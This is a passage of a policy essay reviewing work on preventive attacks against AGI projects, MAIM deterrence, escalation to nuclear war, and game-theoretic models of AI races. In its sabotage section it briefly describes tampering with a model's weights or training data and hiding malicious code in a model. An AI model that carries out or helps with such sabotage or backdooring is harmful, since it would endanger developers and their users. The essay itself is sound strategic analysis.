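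The American government considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union might take action against it or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October.

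Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq then expanded its secret work on nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites and other targets, and the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but it had no nuclear weapons.

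| Target | Attacked? | Could it retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, before August 1949 | No | No |
| Soviet Union, after August 1949 | No | Yes, though at first it had few bombs and limited means of delivering them |
| China, 1960–64 | No | No, until its first test in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes, by Israel | No |
| Iran, from June 2025 | Yes, by Israel and the United States | No |

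In every case where a country attacked, the target had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also considered attacking China in 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. The Soviet Union did not go ahead with the attack.

The threat of nuclear retaliation cannot explain all of these decisions. The United States left the Soviet and Chinese programmes alone even before those countries had a bomb. The Soviet Union could have responded to an attack with a huge conventional war. China was much weaker, but American officials did not expect its bomb to reduce American power much. In terms of the worked example, they thought q would be only a little lower than p.

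This history suggests that an attack on a leading American or Chinese AGI project is unlikely, because both countries have nuclear weapons. It is less reassuring for a country without them that built or hosted such a project. There are only a few cases, though, and none of these governments thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

### Would leaders act on the motive?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

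The RAND analysis uses four main variables, quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. In the worked example, the shift in power is the fall from p to q, the chance that an attack works is part of p, and its cost is c. A government that considers conflict inevitable will expect its rival to use any advantage it gains.

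According to the same analysis, leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect this to happen quickly and give the first country a lasting lead. However, Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack but also less careful about losing control of AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. It also expects China to watch American projects closely and competently, so a breakthrough might end this scepticism.

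A little evidence suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage makes people more aggressive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A more aggressive response does not necessarily mean an attack, and advice in an exercise has much less serious consequences than a decision to go to war.

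Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that people who advise governments could make war more likely by telling leaders how powerful AI might become. Keeping leaders ignorant is also risky, because a sudden breakthrough that nobody had prepared them for may alarm them.

Even a government that believed in superintelligence might not know when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to act. A government watching a nuclear programme can look for a reactor about to start or a stock of weapons-grade uranium. An AI project may advance through many small improvements, any of which could be an ordinary product release or the last chance to stop the project.

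Uncertainty about how dangerous AGI will be could encourage an attack or prevent one. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertain leaders may feel strong pressure to act, but may also hesitate to take a huge risk over an unclear threat. Hesitation seems more likely while the evidence consists mainly of forecasts. Rendall and colleagues expect an attack to become much more likely if a rival's leading AI systems are clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one.

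Fear of retaliation is probably the strongest reason to expect restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that it might not be possible to eliminate the rival's programme. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to avoid being at a rival's mercy.

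The comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis is useful but incomplete. American leaders began with a naval blockade rather than an air strike, and a government worried about a rival's AGI project could likewise start with threats or sanctions. But American leaders also had photographs of the missiles and a clear demand that the Soviet Union could meet by removing them. With AGI, it would be harder to prove what the rival was doing or to check that the rival had stopped.

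Burdette and Demelash add that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the attacker could be the country that already has AGI. It would know from experience what the technology could do, and might expect AGI to help it win. Suppose that its chance of victory is 0.95 now but will fall to 0.5 once its rival has AGI too, and that c and k are both 0.3. War is then worth 1.6 to it, and peace at most 1.2. Nuclear retaliation would still make war a terrible choice, unless the country was confident that AGI could prevent the retaliation.

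A state could also attack a rival's AGI project during a war that began for another reason. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The risk of starting a war is much of what normally deters a state from bombing a rival's data centre, and that deterrent would be gone if China and the United States were already fighting.

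## Whether such an attack could work, and how it could turn nuclear

An attack on an AGI project succeeds only if it stops the work long enough to matter. A missile can wreck a data center, but the company may have copies of the model's weights and more computing power elsewhere, and its engineers will still know how to retrain the model.

If the rival keeps a share s of its computing power and needs T months to replace the rest, it does about s × T months' worth of work in that time, so the attack delays it by about (1 − s) × T months. Destroying 80% of the rival's computing power would delay it by about 14 months if replacement took 18 months. Disabling 10% for one month would delay it by three days. This formula assumes that progress is proportional to computing power, which is only roughly true. Researchers can develop ideas with few chips, but the rival might be unable to train a very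 large model until it had rebuilt everything.

### From espionage to nuclear weapons

Espionage doesn't destroy anything, but it helps an attacker choose targets. Spies who steal a model's weights also narrow the rival's lead. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). The theft helps only until the rival trains a better model, and a thief with fewer chips can run fewer copies of the stolen one.

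Covert sabotage can spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes insiders who tamper with weights or training data and hackers who quietly make the finished model worse. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis doubts that such sabotage would achieve much, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the damage, losing only the work done since then.

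Saboteurs could also attack the hardware. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, is the usual precedent, but Abecassis says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips vary in design and belong to many operators, who could cut the power before a worm reached most of the chips. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued developing AI at a slower pace.

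Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for the think tank IAPS adds some cruder methods. An attacker could hire local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections, or assassinate leading AI researchers. Assassination would destroy knowledge that can't be restored from a backup, but many people at several companies now share that knowledge, and a government would find murder much harder to overlook than a cut cable.

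Delaney also suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so. This might do more lasting damage than spoiling a training run, because a government that believed the claim would hesitate to trust the model with military work. Restoring an earlier copy would not help if nobody knew when the tampering began.

Overt cyber attacks could shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. Engineers might restore service within days if the equipment survives, but replacing ruined chips or large transformers could take many months. The model weights and the staff would be unharmed in either case.

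Bombs and missiles could do more. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attacker that destroyed the data centres and blocked the chips would raise T as well as lower s, because the rival could not replace its losses.

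Wildeford and Delaney had objected a few months earlier that a rival could rebuild, move its training to other sites, or spread the work across many smaller ones. Delaney conceded in a later review that computing is still very centralized, and that protecting it would take so much time and money that the attacker might catch up anyway.

Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 war. In March, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It described structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Fairly cheap weapons can therefore put a large data centre out of action without levelling it.

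The Gulf attacks are less informative about an attack on an AGI project. Many cloud customers can switch to another region, while a big training run needs a huge number of closely connected chips and would be harder to move. The Gulf sites were also within easy range of Iranian drones, in countries without nuclear weapons. A data centre in the middle of the United States is much harder to reach, and the United States can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

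Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States are at the top of Delaney's list. High-altitude explosions would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could wreck electronics and power grids across the country. Delaney thinks American defences probably could not stop every warhead, and that a few explosions might set AI back by years. They would also cut off power to hospitals, water systems and food suppliers, so Americans would be very unlikely to see them as a limited attack on a few companies.

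| Method | What it would destroy | Rough delay | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Nothing, but theft may narrow a lead | None | Everything |
| Covert sabotage | Part of a training run, or some hardware | Days to months | Saved copies, most chips, staff |
| Open cyber attack | Power, cooling, perhaps some chips | Days to months | Weights, most chips, staff |
| Conventional strikes | Particular data centres and power supplies | Months, or years if new chips are unavailable | Copies and computing elsewhere, most staff |
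| High-altitude nuclear explosions | Electronics and power grids over a wide area | Years | Protected or foreign copies, many staff |

Only the last delay comes from Delaney, and the others are rough guesses. All these methods would work better before the rival finished training the system it wanted. After that, the rival could hide copies of the weights in many places and would need only enough chips to run them.

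### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence by sabotage called MAIM. Its escalation ladder starts with espionage and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyber attacks and then to strikes on data centres. Beyond that, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. A rival can back down at any step.

Hendrycks and Schmidt write in TIME that they expect MAIM to become the default, but they also want governments to make it more stable. States would tell each other which projects they would attack, deliberately leave their own AI projects vulnerable by not fortifying their data centres, and gradually allow inspections.

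MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation, and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and might lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM interrupts a project before it is finished. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable system with better verification.

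Their reply is fair, but the comparison with Iran is not very comforting, because those efforts ended in bombing and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

For MAIM to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing and must share some idea of what would provoke an attack. The attacks must also be likely to succeed, and the threat to carry them out must be believable.

### Seeing the project and drawing the line

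Large data centres are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what the models inside can do. Abecassis notes that developers themselves struggle to predict a new model's abilities, and can improve it a lot after its main training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge these abilities. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, makes this difficulty the central objection to MAIM. Arnold also worries that a sudden jump in ability could surprise rivals.

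Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. This defends MAIM against the charge that it creates the problem. They also consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, which makes spying easier. But a government would still need good information before it could use sabotage wisely.

MAIM is supposed to give states better information about rivals' AI projects by giving them the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state needs to know when a rival has crossed the line before it can threaten to respond, but it would get that knowledge only from inspections won by a successful threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail and more likely to start a wider conflict.

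Hendrycks's example of where the line might be is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He considers this "intelligence recursion" the most plausible route to a sudden lead and expects it to take months. Abecassis points out that others think it could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Even if it took months, a line so close to superintelligence would leave little room for error.

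A rival might also approach the line in small steps, which strategists call "salami slicing". Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion has arguably already entered its early stages. Moving the line back to ordinary AI development would also prohibit many useful products, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research.

Red lines can deter even when they are vague. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack, and that nobody has tested this by taking down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots near NATO countries, who don't know exactly what would get them shot down but would probably be more aggressive if they knew that nothing would.

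These analogies are limited because the attacker in each case knows it is doing something hostile to another country. A company automating research in its own offices may sincerely see this as normal business, and its government may not even know how far the work has gone. Talks between governments could reduce this misunderstanding, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, but only if both sides are willing to discuss their most secret projects.

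### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Abecassis argues that sabotage would only delay a project, and that a delay is a weak deterrent if the prize is world domination. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

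Suppose a rival is deciding whether to continue a project that might be sabotaged. Let G be the value of completing the project and L the loss if sabotage ruins it, both compared with giving up. If sabotage works with probability d, continuing is worth (1 − d)G − dL, so the rival gives up only if d is greater than G/(G + L).

| What the rival expects | How often sabotage must work to deter it |
|---|---|
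| An attack costs only the project (L = 0) | Even certain sabotage leaves it no worse off for trying |
| An attack also costs a tenth of the prize | More than 91% of the time |
| An attack costs as much as the prize is worth | More than 50% |
| An attack costs nine times as much as the prize is worth | More than 10% |
| An attack costs a tenth of the prize, but both sides will slow down if the rival stops, which is worth half the prize | More than 45% |

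The first row is Rehman and his co-authors' objection. The next three show why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from sabotage towards broader punishment. If the attacker cannot reliably stop the project, it has to threaten something terrible. The last row supports MAIM, because a rival has less to gain from racing if everyone agrees to slow down. Delaney likewise thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI.

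Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. Such a country would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its project and refused to talk, other states would learn that it was hostile and could consider more serious action. Such action might slow the country down, but it would also bring the states involved closer to war.

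The threat of sabotage must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation, and that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In a comment under their article, a defender of MAIM calls such a promise "effective hardening" and admits it is plausible and destabilizing.

Other proposals would make sabotage less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on the ideas that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience is attractive if the main danger is an attack, since a state has less reason to strike a project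 it cannot stop. But protection could also shield a bid for domination, which is why MAIM's defenders want to keep data centres exposed.

### How a limited attack could escalate

Delaney estimates probabilities for the chain of events behind MAIM, taking the United States as the leader. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

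Multiplying the same numbers gives about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one person's guesses, and most such confrontations might still end without nuclear weapons. But China would already have used force against the United States, and neither government would have got what it wanted.

The victim might retaliate against the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's code and methods. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little chance of competing. If Russian agents disabled a data centre during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might well blame China. They could also mistake an ordinary fire or software failure for sabotage.

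Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. Attribution doesn't affect the delay that sabotage causes, but the victim's response depends almost entirely on whom it blames.

A strike can provoke a larger response than the attacker intended, even if the victim correctly identifies the attacker. IAPS notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a strike on it may look like preparation for a larger war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 American nuclear policy said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja credit this hint of nuclear retaliation with protecting the power grid, but it makes their own escalation ladder more dangerous, because shutting down a power plant to stop a data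 centre is also an attack on the grid.

An escalation ladder is meant to give both sides time to negotiate. Abecassis thinks starting with small attacks would help the attacker show its resolve. But each attack also gives the victim a reason to prove that it cannot be bullied, which it could do by retaliating.

Some attacks could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. Armed forces use some of the same communications, satellites and power supplies for conventional and nuclear operations. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that attacking such systems for a conventional purpose might make an enemy fear a nuclear first strike. A cyber attack on a data centre that also served the military, or on the power grid around it, could have the same effect. Delaney notes that governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks,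 but an official facing a sudden blackout may not be sure the isolation has held.

Missiles raise a similar difficulty, because most of China's missiles that can reach the American mainland are there to carry nuclear warheads. If China fired one with a conventional warhead at a data centre in Texas, American radar could not show whether the warhead was nuclear, and the president would have perhaps half an hour to decide how to respond. Sabotage by agents already in the country would not cause this confusion, which may be one reason to expect sabotage before a missile strike.

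China could slow American AI without striking the United States by blockading Taiwan or damaging its chip factories. Existing data centres would keep running, but new ones would lose access to most of their chips. The United States might respond with force for reasons that have little to do with AI, including its interest in defending Taiwan. If war followed, attacks on data centres would also seem less outlandish, as Delaney points out.

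### A deliberate nuclear strike

A state could also decide from the start to destroy a rival's AGI project with nuclear weapons. This might solve some of the coverage problems, since a nuclear weapon destroys a large area and an attacker using an electromagnetic pulse would not need to know where every data centre is. But the attacker would be accepting a very high risk of immediate retaliation to avoid domination that is only forecast.

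The literature gives much better support to the idea that a smaller attack could escalate to nuclear war than to the idea that a government would open with a nuclear strike. Delaney lists nuclear strikes but says they are much less likely than the milder options. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models, but they do not say that the war would begin with nuclear weapons. A government would have to reject or exhaust every less drastic method before choosing a nuclear first strike, while escalation requires only that two governments misjudge how the other will respond.

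Nobody has sabotaged an AGI project on a scale that would test these arguments. The argument that an attack could escalate relies on how nuclear powers have behaved in other crises, and so far they have avoided major direct wars with one another. A deliberate strike might become more likely if a government were certain that its rival was weeks away from superintelligence and that sabotage had failed. By then the two countries would probably already be in open conflict.

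### Enforcing a treaty by force

In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international agreement to stop the development of advanced AI. Abecassis quotes him as writing that its members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten quotes another passage, where Yudkowsky says that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

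MIRI researchers published a fuller draft agreement in 2025. It would ban training above a certain amount of computing, move large groups of chips to places where inspectors can monitor them, and allow sabotage or military action against a dangerous project if other measures failed.

MAIM permits AI development until a project looks threatening, but the treaty would set a limit long before then, and crossing it would provoke an attack. Abecassis favours limits on advanced chip factories or on concentrations of computing, because outsiders can monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. He accepts that the world would have to wait for some of AI's benefits. Because the treaty's members would also be giving up superintelligence, a strike would look less like an attempt to keep a lead.

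Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that countries would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. They expect deterrence to come first and lead to inspections and enforceable agreements. Abecassis wants deterrence to begin much earlier in AI development. Both plans depend on the target believing the threat of force.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects that arms control that counts and caps weapons does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over the industrial resources needed to develop it. The institute also argues that a slowdown would help China, which is behind in models and hardware and could use the time to catch up.

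The first objection is weaker against a treaty that counts chips. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that a working cluster is in some ways harder to hide than a nuclear weapon, because it needs electricity, and that chip factories are also fairly hard to hide. But a limit on computing would become less effective as researchers learned to train strong models with fewer chips or to spread training over many small sites. The members would then have to lower the limit and inspect more of the ordinary economy.

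A nuclear-armed country that refused to join would be the hardest case. An airstrike on its data centre would carry much the same risk of retaliation as an attack under MAIM, whatever the treaty said. Support from both the United States and China would help a great deal in enforcing the treaty against smaller countries, but less if one of the two decided to leave.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the forbidden project is to kill everyone. If extinction would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war, a strike that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point could justify raising the chance of nuclear war by up to 10 points. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence under present conditions, so he can accept a large risk of war. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that the strike would only delay the project by a year,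 should accept very little risk of war. Treaty members would probably disagree about this when they had to decide whether to attack.

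## How racing makes developers take more risk

An AI race can end in disaster even without an attack. Safety work uses time, computing power and staff that a developer could use to get ahead. The first to build a powerful system may win most of the money or military advantage, but everyone suffers if the system escapes control. A developer that skimps on safety therefore gains all of the extra speed but bears only part of the extra danger.

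Mathematical models of this problem produce conflicting results on whether greater danger would slow the race. They show what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions, and real companies and governments may not fit those assumptions.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

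A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster if it does, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.

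In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, so the gain and the loss must be equal. This gives se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(ne), which is the paper's formula. If s comes out above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take no risk. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose s = 0.4, so the chance is 60%. Adding teams raises the danger because each team is less likely to win, and a team's own risk-taking hurts it only if it wins.

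The spread of capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If μ is 2, even two teams with an enmity of 1 choose complete safety, because the more capable team usually wins anyway. If μ is close to 0, cutting corners decides the race, so the teams take almost no precautions.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from their formulas.

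| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams have some information than when they have none. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks, so in the middle case each team's safety is proportional to its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

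When teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, but it must keep its safety low enough that the runner-up doesn't try to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up could win only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams, so the runner-up gives up if s is no greater than Δ/e. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the leader needs a lead of at least 0.5 to choose complete safety, and in three out of four races its lead is smaller.

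Adding competitors can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the strongest of five than of two.

The result about information is a poor argument for secrecy, because the safest teams in the model do not know even their own capability, and a real developer learns about its capability whenever it tests an AI system. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements.

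*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model in which learning about rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower risk. For example, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, which lowers risk. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

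### Why shared ruin might not deter anyone

It seems natural to expect that competitors would slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not, because the disaster would also hit a country that stayed out of the race. In the May 2026 version of his model, two countries compete to deploy an AGI worth V, and deploying it costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case the leader gets most of its value and the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

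- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country prefers to lead if the first payoff is higher than the second. Both payoffs include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out and the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. The country therefore deploys once V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). If the winner takes everything, S is 0 and this threshold is I/π.

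It does affect whether deployment is a good idea. With S = 0, the leader can expect a net gain only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a country in it deploys an AGI even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

For example, let I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. The two thresholds are then 12.5 and 37.5. If V is 30, leading is worth −6 and following is worth −20, so each country rushes to lead. Both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get 0.

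Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In his version of a nuclear standoff, a country that does not attack survives, so waiting is worth 0. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and V what the attacker gains if the strike succeeds. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, a threshold that rises with D.

| Damage D | AGI, racing a rival (π = 0.8) | AGI, no rival (π = 0.8) | Nuclear first strike (π = 0.8) | Nuclear first strike (π = 0.1) |
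|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 262.5 | 9,100 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 | 2,512.5 | 90,100 |

Each figure is the value of V above which a country acts when I = 10. The third and fourth columns are identical because their formulas are the same. Nuclear deterrence works in this model only because a country can avoid the disaster by waiting. A government that expected to be attacked anyway would not believe that waiting could avoid it.

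A larger D makes the decision to deploy a worse one, but it does not make a country deploy when it would otherwise have waited. Tan's statement that a larger D widens the suicide region is true but can give the wrong impression on this point.

The probability of disaster, unlike its size, affects the decision because the leader wins the prize only if its AGI is safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold for deployment would rise from 12.5 to 50. This weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. He assumes that countries would learn from such a disaster that D is larger than they thought, but they might also learn that their own systems are less safe.

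A larger D can also make a country take more risk. If a country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, leading has an extra benefit equal to D times the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, a country that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75% will deploy at 6.25 instead of 12.5. Both countries can believe their own AGI would be safer, and then those most worried about disaster have the most reason to hurry.

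### When restraint can be stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a nuclear example in which building weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, but a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. Both countries build them, and the result is a standoff that leaves each 1 worse off than if neither had built them.

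In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

If a country accelerates while the other holds back, its expected prize increases by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 when A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The table shows what a country gets when c is smaller or larger than this increase.

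| Who accelerates | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 60 | 60 |
| This country only | 70 | 50 |
| The rival only | 30 | 10 |
| Both countries | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

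Katzke and Futerman call this second kind of game a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. The greater the danger, the less a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. With the numbers above, that threshold is 67% if c is 30, 20% if c is 100 and 2% if c is 1,000.

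A danger that large could make restraint attractive even to countries that hardly trust each other, if both governments believe the danger is real. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries view the risks and rewards the same way, which is optimistic for the United States and China. They also assume that AGI developed at the baseline pace imposes the cost c on no one.

Restraint looks less likely if the countries have more hostile options. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a one-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

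### Why the models disagree

Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues that once a rival has decided to race, a country does better by racing too. In the table above, a country whose rival accelerates gains 20 by accelerating as well, whether c is 10 or 30, because the shared cost cancels, as it does in Tan's model. They disagree about whether the rival's decision is still open. Tan describes a race already under way and assumes the rival will press ahead, while Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose at the start, when each can still hope that the other will hold back.

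The models also treat waiting differently. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares leading and following at a single moment, when π is the same for both. His model is formally in continuous time, but he leaves the value of waiting to future work. Waiting could be worth a great deal if both countries did it. If four years of research give π = 0.8, his formula gives π = 0.96 after eight years. Leading would then be worth about 15 instead of −6 in the earlier example with V = 30.

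One country's restraint might also reduce the danger even if its rival went ahead. Abraham and colleagues assume that it doesn't, because they keep c the same whether one country accelerates or both do, though they suggest changing this in later work. If the second country to accelerate added more than 20 to c, it would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

A higher payoff for the follower also makes racing less attractive in both models. Tan expects the follower to get almost nothing and to lose its independence, while Abraham and colleagues allow B to be large. Even with a higher payoff, though, Tan's threshold would not depend on D. It would depend on D only if the follower were safer from the disaster than the leader, or if the rival were willing to wait.

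Tan's conclusion is therefore most convincing for the last weeks of a race between two countries that are both ready to deploy and cannot communicate, and much less convincing for the earlier years, when each can watch the other and change course.

### Races that last for years

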